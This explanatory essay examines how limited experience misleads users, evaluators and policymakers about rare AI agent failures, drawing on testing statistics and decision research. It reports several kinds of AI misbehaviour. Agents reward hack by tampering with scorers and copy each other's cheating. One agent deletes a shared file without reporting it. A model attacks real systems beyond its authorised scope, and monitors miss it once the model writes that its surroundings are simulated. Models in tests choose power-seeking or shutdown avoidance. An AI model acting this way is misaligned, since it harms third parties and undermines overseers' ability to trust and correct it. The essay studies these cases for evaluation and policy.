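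There is less research on how people check the output of current AI, and some of it relies on self-reports. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those who were more confident in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Their confidence may have been justified, since AI does some jobs well enough to need little checking. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, which suggests that some users replace routine approval with watching for trouble.

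Even a reasonable cut in checking can mislead the person who makes it. If an agent fails on one task in 100 and a programmer catches 95% of the failures, then in 10,000 tasks the programmer sees 95 failures and misses five. Suppose a new version fails on one task in 1,000, and the programmer checks less and catches 40% of the failures. In another 10,000 tasks, the programmer sees four failures and misses six. The programmer sees 96% fewer failures, although slightly more are getting through.

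### Near misses

Some users will see a severe failure begin but cause no harm. Suppose the agent tries to delete the live database, and the command fails only because the agent's access token expired that morning. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. The programmer may conclude that the company is well protected, or that it came within hours of losing the database.

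In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied how people's interpretations of near misses affect their decisions. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened removed this effect and encouraged precautions. They found the same pattern in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

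Being reassured by a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If a permission rule blocked the deletion, the programmer has learned that the rule works, but also that the agent issues such commands. For example, the programmer might have thought that the agent would try to delete live data once in 100,000 tasks and that the rule would stop 90% of attempts. That implies one disaster in a million tasks. After seeing the rule work, the programmer might expect it to stop 95% of attempts, but also expect an attempt once in 10,000 tasks. The expected rate of disasters is then one in 200,000 tasks, five times higher than before, even though the programmer trusts the rule more. If an expired token had blocked the deletion instead, the programmer would have no such reason for reassurance, because nobody set the token to expire in order to protect the database.

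Programmers who use AI agents may never hear of some near misses. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes the "auto mode" of Claude Code, in which a second AI system checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. The agent receives the reason for the block and continues, perhaps by another route. The user is asked what to do only after three blocks in a row. This saves the user many interruptions, but someone who reads only the finished work could miss a single blocked deletion.

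### What a clean record can rule out

Evaluators can calculate how much a run of successful tests shows. As with a user's tasks, the chance of *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of failure on each. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

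| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,500 | 1 in 830 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

After 200 tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than 1.5% of the time, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 200 tests less than 5% of the time. At a million tasks a day, a 1.5% failure rate would still mean 15,000 failures a day. The 1.5% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. One failure in the 200 tests would raise the limit to about 2.4%.

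Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive automated cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

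Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. The random error in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Testing software is faster than driving, but developers replace AI models every few months, so a record of no failures can go out of date just as a user's impressions do.

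Counting near misses can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that one in 20 destructive commands gets past a company's safeguards. If the company finds no destructive commands, blocked or not, in the logs of 2,500 tasks, then they occur at most once in 830 tasks, and one gets past the safeguards at most once in about 17,000. This works only if the company knows how often its safeguards fail, which may be hard to measure.

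Missed failures raise the limit. If the person or program checking the results finds only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses an automated monitor to find cheating in records of its tests. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

The rule also fails if the tests influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they copied one another's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The habit also carried over when agents had new problems and an empty shared record. Of those that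 had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

If agents work in groups of ten that either all cheat or all behave, 200 clean runs amount to only 20 independent tests, and the cheating rate could be as high as 14%. A company whose agents share their work might therefore see no cheating for months and then a lot in one day.

### How many users would see an agent cheat

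Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check or get a better score, such as by tampering with the program that scores the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, lists reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

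The next table shows how many users would see no cheating in 50 runs if these rates applied to their work, the runs were independent, and the users noticed every cheat.

| Model | Cheating rate | Users who would see none in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2% |

Two-thirds of GPT-6.2 Astra's users would have seen no cheating, much as in the earlier example of a 1% failure rate. Most users of the other two models would have seen some, so lack of exposure could not explain why they weren't worried about it.

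But users will not notice every cheat, because a successful one looks like finished work. In one of Gray Swan's tests, described by Faisal, someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The person who asked would have seen the extra space and might have been satisfied. If users noticed only one cheat in four, 60% of Claude Fable 5.2's users would see none in 50 runs, compared with 12% if they noticed every cheat.

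The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same measured cheating rate as Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the true rate is 1.2%, 55% of its users would see no cheating in 50 runs, compared with 2% if it is 7.8%.

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one of them and never in the others. If each user did only one kind of task, and the 25 kinds were equally popular, 96% of users would never see that model cheat.

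Gray Swan chose these test scenarios to measure cheating, although it describes the tasks as ordinary. The average doesn't represent ordinary use because it weights every scenario equally, regardless of how often users encounter such situations. Programmers may see less cheating than the tracker suggests if their tasks offer few shortcuts, or more if they often give the agent impossible tasks.

A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other failures. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading models but were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model at the top of Gray Swan's list. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra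 carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Those results don't apply directly to GPT-6.2 Astra, but they show that a newer model can behave worse in some circumstances than the models it replaces.

### Forecasting from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether each test ended in failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce 999 refusals and one dangerous answer, and a test that asks once will probably record a refusal. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer to each request, either by asking many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

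They then look at the requests with the highest probabilities. Among 100 requests, the worst might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. Among 1,000 requests, the worst is likely to be more dangerous, simply because there are more of them. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues used a result from the statistics of extreme values, which predicts that for large *n*

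−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. They estimated the constants from the ten worst requests in the test and used the formula to predict the worst request in a much larger set.

The next table gives an invented example. The first two rows are measurements, and the others follow from the formula.

| Number of requests | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst request |
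|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

An evaluator who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers and might call the model safe. But according to the forecast, among a million requests, somebody will probably find one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 15 tries.

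The chance of at least one dangerous answer can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce one. When a model answers *n* requests once each, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the probability that one request produces a dangerous answer. If that probability is one in 50,000 for each request, a hundred thousand requests would produce at least one dangerous answer 86% of the time.

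Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates matter more here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

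The researchers also examined whether models would make choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown when developers gave them different roles, such as health assistant or salesperson. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the models only answered multiple-choice questions, and their answers may not predict what an agent does over a long task.

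A factor of ten is a large error for someone deciding whether to release a model, but without a forecast the evaluator would know much less. After 900 tests without a failure, for example, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 failures in the next 90,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold, but people send deployed models billions of requests a day. A developer would therefore have to assume that the formula holds far beyond the range the researchers checked.

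The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. If a company tests an agent only on copies of databases, no formula can predict from those results what will happen when customers connect it to live ones. Developers can reduce this problem by testing on samples of earlier use, but those samples will miss the new kinds of work that people give new models.

### People who look for faults

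Some evaluators, known as red teamers, can also see too many failures because they deliberately try to make systems misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) and AISI ran a month-long competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents do harmful things and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. If ordinary messages led to harmful actions at the same rate, someone who sent 30 a day would see an AI agent do something harmful about once a day.

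Red teamers' experiences also vary greatly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million red-teaming attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, but only 26% of the people ever succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, nearly everyone who made a few hundred attempts would have succeeded. Skill and persistence therefore matter a great deal, and a red teamer who succeeds every day may overestimate how often other people will, just as a user who has never seen a failure may underestimate it.

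Public complaints are selected in a similar way, since few people write a post to say that an agent did what they asked. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 41% as causing no real damage, 38% as causing a recoverable loss and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. If even a few of the severe ones are accurate, such failures happen outside laboratories. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports, because the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

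Looking for faults is still useful, because it can reveal failures that ordinary testing would take years to find. Jones and colleagues note that it can also find failures too rare to occur in practice, and miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place. To turn a red teamer's result into a risk for ordinary users, an evaluator needs a second number:

chance of failure = chance that the dangerous situation arises × chance of failure in that situation

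Suppose a model misbehaves in 80% of tests that give it an impossible task and a way to break the rules. If one ordinary task in 100 creates such a situation, users will see misbehaviour in one task in 125. If only one in 100,000 does, they will see it in one task in 125,000. Red teaming measures how often the model misbehaves in these situations, but not how often ordinary use creates them. A user's own record gives some evidence about the overall rate of misbehaviour, but a clean record cannot show whether the model behaved safely in such situations or whether they never arose.

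### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 evaluators experienced failures that their own tests had not predicted. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched for such incidents in July and found three in 141,006 test runs. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what models wrote and did) found the same four and no others as serious.

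AISI reported a separate case involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for its test and the safeguards Anthropic puts on generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that were outside the test's scope and affected real people and organisations.

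Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, to see how often models would do something seriously harmful. The table compares the results. The four incidents Anthropic found involved seven runs, and the definitions of harmful behaviour differ somewhat between rows.

| Where evaluators looked | Runs with harmful or unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |
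| AISI's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Runs in Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

Neither the first row nor the last shows how common the behaviour is in real use. The wider search in the last row included huge numbers of transcripts in which a model had no reason or opportunity to attack anything, while the simulation in the first row used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore thinks that 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would give, and says it doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use. It considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

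The failures were also clustered. In four of the seven runs, the model attacked the same target in repetitions of the same exercise, and one outside company had built all the exercises involved. The rule of three requires independent runs, but a single configuration error caused all of these failures.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its testing before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, so more runs of the old tests would not have filled this gap.

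Staff who used the model did not provide a warning either. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some exercises that rewarded the model for staying within appropriate limits, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The employees may have been right about its usefulness, but using it did not show them how it would act when it could not finish a task within the rules.

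Newer models did better in the simulation. Claude Opus 5 did something seriously harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Like Mythos 5, they did so only after stating that their surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. They were right, which makes the result hard to interpret. These tests overstate the danger in ordinary use if models behave worse when they conclude that nothing is real, but understate it if models behave better when they recognise a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement.

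Automated checking had a related weakness. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. Without the model's written reasoning in its input, the monitor flagged about 50%. An evaluator relying only on this monitor could therefore have seen little sign of a serious failure. Anthropic found that other safeguards, including new monitors that can halt a run, would have caught the behaviour.

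### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic also publishes an overall rating of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating rose from "very low" to "low" in the report covering February to July.

In support of the rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier models. This resembles the programmer's reasoning from six safe months. Anthropic has far more evidence than the programmer, including tests designed to find faults and models it deliberately trained to misbehave, but it too has to assume that new models resemble old ones. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that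 their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow larger.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

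The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the company's argument without new tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the review's conclusions did not change.

How long the reassurance lasts depends partly on why METR agreed. If a model has caused no catastrophe because it lacks the ability, its record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

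## How experience shapes policymakers' judgments

A minister who reads a review like METR's has to decide whether a low risk today calls for rules on future systems, and may also use an AI assistant every day to draft letters. Experiments with politicians and civil servants give little reason to expect that misleading experience affects officials' judgments less than other people's, even though officials have advisers and must answer for their mistakes. These experiments deal with loans, taxes, schools and disasters, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

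### Politicians and ordinary citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave several hundred members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decisions as several thousand citizens. In one decision, a government had lent $500 million to small businesses and expected full repayment. After five years, it was short by either $50 million or $200 million, depending on the version. The department in charge asked for another $100 million and predicted that it would recover both the new money and the shortfall. The paper's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, reports that 84% of politicians supported the request, compared with 71% of citizens.

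Sheffer and Loewen call this the sunk-cost fallacy in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). The fallacy is continuing with a project because of what you have already spent on it. But if the department's prediction is right, $100 million will bring in $150 million or $300 million, which is a good investment whatever happened before. The politicians may have trusted the department more than the citizens did, even though its last prediction had been wrong. A bigger loss also did not make them more willing to continue. Support was 86% with the small shortfall and 81% with the large one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

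The evidence on framing is clearer. In a scenario about a disease outbreak, people chose between a certain result and a gamble, and only the emphasis on gains or losses varied. The share of politicians who chose the gamble rose from 41% when the wording emphasised gains to 80% when it emphasised losses. The share of citizens rose almost as much, from 36% to 71%. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that framing also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. A minister might therefore respond differently to "this rule would prevent 90 of the 100 data losses we expect" and "ten data losses would still happen with this rule".

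Politicians also tended to prefer whichever of two economic plans the researchers described as current policy. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that this tendency was stronger among politicians than among citizens, but the figures were 67% for politicians and 64% for citizens, with overlapping confidence intervals, so there may be no difference.

In all these experiments, politicians read about a problem and answered once. The results suggest that politicians respond to descriptions much as other people do, but the experiments did not test what politicians learn from events they have lived through.

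### Central bankers and the inflation they remember

In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017) tested whether members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, set aside their own experience of inflation. Members should find this easier than most people, because they know the history of inflation and receive forecasts from the Federal Reserve's staff. For each member since 1951, the researchers calculated the forecast that someone would make from the inflation during that member's lifetime, then compared it with the staff's forecast and with the forecasts that members submitted for reports to Congress.

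Members gave the inflation they had lived through a weight of about 37% in their forecasts. If the rest of the weight went to the staff forecast, a member whose experience suggested 4% inflation would forecast about 2.7% when the staff forecast 2%.

Experience also predicted how members voted. At the same meeting, members whose lifetime experience implied higher inflation were more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the experience-based forecast raised the chance of such a dissent by about a third and lowered the chance of a dissent for looser policy by about as much. The researchers roughly estimate that interest rates in the 2000s would often have been half a percentage point to a full point lower if members had relied on the staff's forecasts alone.

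Researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up with high inflation, so other explanations are possible. Members at the same meeting all faced the same economy, so comparing them rules out economic conditions as the explanation. But members of different ages also studied economics in different decades, and their teachers may have influenced them as much as the inflation they lived through. High inflation may also have made some members dislike inflation more without changing what they expected, though Malmendier and colleagues point out that this does not easily explain the members' forecasts.

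Relying on experience seems to have been a mistake here. In earlier research the paper cites, Christina and David Romer found that the committee's forecasts were less accurate when they departed from the staff's.

If a minister weighed AI risk in the same way, the result would depend on what the minister had experienced. Suppose advisers put the chance of a serious failure at 1% a year, and the minister has never experienced one. Giving 37% of the weight to that experience would lower the estimate to 0.63%, which is a substantial discount but far from ignoring the risk. The weight could well be different for AI, because everyone lives through some inflation every year, while a minister may never experience a severe AI failure in a whole career.

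### What officials learn from research

Civil servants often have studies to draw on when they prepare decisions, and *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examined how they use them. The study's 400 participants came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency employees.

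Participants imagined a programme meant to raise school enrolment from 90% and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. They then saw invented results from two studies and assigned probabilities again. Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about such programmes.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the new results with a number *k*:

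new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's result − old estimate)

Someone with a *k* of 0 ignores the study, and someone with a *k* of 1 adopts its result. Under Bayes' theorem, if beliefs and results both follow bell curves, *k* should be

*k* = *v*(old) / [*v*(old) + *v*(study)]

where *v* is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. People should therefore move a long way if they were unsure and the study is precise, and only a little if they were sure and the study is rough.

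Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. In one analysis, *k* was 0.17 higher when the results were better than they had expected. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and has a *k* of 0.67 for good news and 0.5 for bad. A result of 4 raises the estimate by 1.3 points, to 3.3, while a result of 0 lowers it by only 1 point, to 1.

Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies of cash payments to families, these two biases would leave a person expecting a gain of 4.5 points instead of 4.1. The person's 95% range would also be too narrow, at 2.2 points instead of 3.2.

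The individual measurements were noisy. Only 55% of the values of *k* fell between 0 and 1, and among those the effect of good news was not statistically significant. Policymakers and researchers did not differ significantly in bias, so expertise may offer little protection against it.

Ignoring how precise the evidence is would be a serious mistake in judging rare AI failures. Suppose one department reports no disasters in 200 sessions with an AI agent, and another reports none in 20,000. By the rule of three, the first record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and the second with up to 0.015%. An official who hears only that both trials went well may find them equally reassuring.

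Research can nevertheless change what governments do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited some of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors in their study, all of whom were attending a convention, to a 45-minute session about studies of letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a mayor's municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Inviting a mayor raised it by about 4 points, assuming the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away.

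In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could give up part of an experimental budget to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They were willing to pay about $36 on average. They changed their estimates more after large studies than after small ones, though probably less than Bayes' theorem implies they should, and about a quarter did not change them at all. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials gave more weight to good news than to bad, but their results were too imprecise to rule it out.

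The mayors' response to the session is good evidence that officials don't act only on personal experience. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and the taxes come in soon afterwards. Requiring someone to approve an AI agent's changes to public records takes staff time every day, and nobody sees the failures it prevents. The mayors also didn't have to overrule months of good experience, as officials warned about AI might have to.

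### Paying for relief rather than preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief after a disaster, but on average it gained none from spending on preparation, such as flood protection.

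From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparation. Preparation seems to have been the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it, or about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next election cycle. That is about $7 of damage prevented for every dollar spent, or about $15 when damage prevented in later years is discounted and included.

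The standard error of the estimate implies a return of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar within one cycle, and most of that range is well above the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, so the next project on the list would probably return less than the most urgent ones did.

Voters may have several reasons for not rewarding preparation. A relief payment reaches a particular household, often within weeks, and the household knows who sent it. A levee gives everyone a little protection, and a flood may not test it until after the president who funded it has left office. Even then, residents don't see the damage it prevented.

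Officials may also draw a narrow lesson from a disaster. Two officials of the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's growing focus on relief came partly from criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The critics had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims afterwards. Relief spending fits this account, rising from 6 cents per dollar of damage in the three years before the 1992 election to 16 cents before the 1996 election and 59 cents before the 2004 election.

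The timing does not prove that the two disasters caused the change, because administrations changed too. Two officials' recollections also may not represent the whole agency. But if the account is right, the disasters moved policy towards better repair rather than fewer losses. A government that suffers a failure like PocketOS's might similarly buy better backups and leave its agents' permissions unchanged. The backups would be useful, but they would not help if the next agent leaked the records instead of deleting them.

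Living through a disaster does not seem to make voters favor preparation more. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and disaster relief. People badly affected by disasters gave about as much to preparation as people who were hardly affected. The estimated difference was $0.6 million, with a margin of error of about $2 million, so the survey could have detected even a modest effect. Official records of damage and injuries in people's home counties did not predict their answers any better.

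A short description had more influence. Some participants, chosen at random, read that preparation greatly reduces damage and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $5 million more to preparation than the other participants, who gave about $44 million. People who live through a flood learn that floods happen, but not how much a levee would have saved. However, the budget was hypothetical, and participants answered minutes after reading the text.

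Even without that information, people wanted to spend nearly half the money on preparation. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the federal government spent about 6% of its combined relief and preparation budget on preparation. Voters may approve of preparation when asked about it in a survey but not think of it when they vote.

### Insurance after a flood

Disasters can change how people protect themselves, at least for a while. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States. The number of people with insurance jumped in the year after a flood, then steadily fell back to its earlier level. Insurance also rose, at one-third the rate, in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with flooded ones.

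People in the dry communities mostly knew of the flood from news and conversation, and they responded a third as much as people in the flooded communities. This is a rough comparison of description with experience. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a flood in another town is weaker evidence of danger to one's own house. The gap therefore does not measure how much people undervalue reports.

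Gallagher found that the pattern best fitted a model in which people update their beliefs correctly but forget past floods or never knew of them. Suppose a town floods once in 100 years on average, and residents estimate the yearly risk from the last ten years. There is a 90% chance that they saw no flood in that time and so estimate the risk as zero. After a flood, they estimate it as one in ten, which is ten times too high. If no other flood follows, their estimate returns to zero a decade later, although the actual risk has not changed.

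Gallagher (2014) notes that homeowners gave little weight to floods from many years earlier, even though detailed maps already summarised the risk. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke report estimates that more than two-thirds of US properties exposed to flooding have no insurance.

Homeowners decide about insurance repeatedly, but a law stays in force until someone repeals it. A government that legislates in the year after an AI failure could therefore keep a good precaution, or a bad one, long after the alarm has faded. Officials who overestimate the risk tenfold when they write rules may ban useful systems, or guard against the last failure and overlook more likely ones.

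### Misjudging a risk and answering to voters

An official may neglect a rare risk even after judging it correctly. Suppose a minister knows there is a 2% chance each year that an AI agent will cause a failure costing $2 billion. Checks costing $10 million a year would halve that chance and save $20 million a year on average, so they are worth buying for the country.

The checks look less attractive to a minister who will serve four years. They would raise the chance that nothing goes wrong during the term from 92% to 96%, but they would cost $40 million that could have paid for something voters notice. A minister who refuses to fund them may understand the risk perfectly and be responding to the incentives that Healy and Malhotra describe.

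Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by varying how much officials have to fear from voters. In the loan experiment, Sheffer and colleagues told some politicians that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Support was 81% among these politicians and 86% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. An imaginary election is a weak substitute for a real one, but the result suggests that most of the politicians gave their own opinion of the loan.

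The Brazilian mayors provide a more realistic test because some could not stand for re-election. Those mayors were about as likely as the others to attend the session and start sending letters, so the hope of winning votes probably does not explain the response. The central bankers do not face voters at all, so their reliance on the inflation they remember is the best evidence that experience can affect officials' own judgments of risk.

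The two problems need different solutions. More accurate information could help a minister who thinks a failure is impossible. It would not help a minister who already knows the odds, but a law requiring the department to publish whether it had made the checks might. Voters and auditors could then see a decision that would otherwise stay hidden until something went wrong.

### From an office assistant to an agent

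Suppose a minister's experience of AI comes mainly from an assistant that drafts letters and summarises reports. If it works well, the minister may become more willing to approve an agent that can change people's benefit records. Even if both systems run on the same model, their risks can differ, because risk also depends on what a system has permission to do, whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect, and how much harm a mistake causes.

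| | Assistant that drafts letters | Agent that changes benefit records |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1 task in 100 | 1 task in 1,000 |
| Mistakes that staff miss | 5% | 100% |
| Average harm from a missed mistake | $50 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm per task | 2.5 cents | $20 |

The agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its expected harm per task is 800 times as high. From using the assistant for letters, the minister would learn roughly how often it makes mistakes, but nothing about the other two rows for the agent, because staff read every letter before it goes out and a clumsy letter rarely does much harm.

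Officials could make the same mistake with results from a whole department. The state transportation employees who grew less worried about their AI assistants' accuracy may have been right about those assistants. But their experience would be weak evidence that an agent could safely control traffic signals, because a wrong instruction could cause an accident before anyone reviewed it.

Office work also gives models little reason to use their more dangerous abilities. A minister who asked Claude Mythos 5 to summarise a report on pensions would probably have seen a helpful summary, but nothing to indicate how the model behaved in AISI's cybersecurity test. The model's good behaviour would have been real, but the request gave it no reason to break into anything.

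A poor assistant can mislead the minister in the opposite direction. If it invents references and misses the point of long documents, the minister may conclude that AI is too incompetent to threaten a hospital's computers. But AI's abilities are uneven, and an attacker can let a model try thousands of times and needs only one attempt to work. Such an attacker could ignore the kind of failures that the minister sees and has to correct.

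## Ways to convey risks that people have not experienced

A minister who has used AI only to draft letters may not know that an AI agent can delete people's benefit records. A demonstration could show them. If the minister knows this can happen but not how often, a clearly presented number would help more than a demonstration. People can also know the odds and still act as if a disaster won't happen, and psychologists have tried to change this by letting people watch simulated outcomes. Each method can also mislead people, for example by making a rare failure seem common.

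### How simulated experience works

Simulated experience means outcomes drawn from a model of a risk and shown one at a time. For an AI agent that loses data in one task out of 100, it would work like this:

1. Testers estimate how often each outcome occurs, which here is 99% for a correct result and 1% for lost data.
2. A computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.01, the screen shows a task that lost data. Otherwise it shows a task that went well.
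3. The official presses a button to see another task, and keeps going for as many tasks as needed.
4. The official estimates how often the agent loses data, or decides whether it may work unsupervised.

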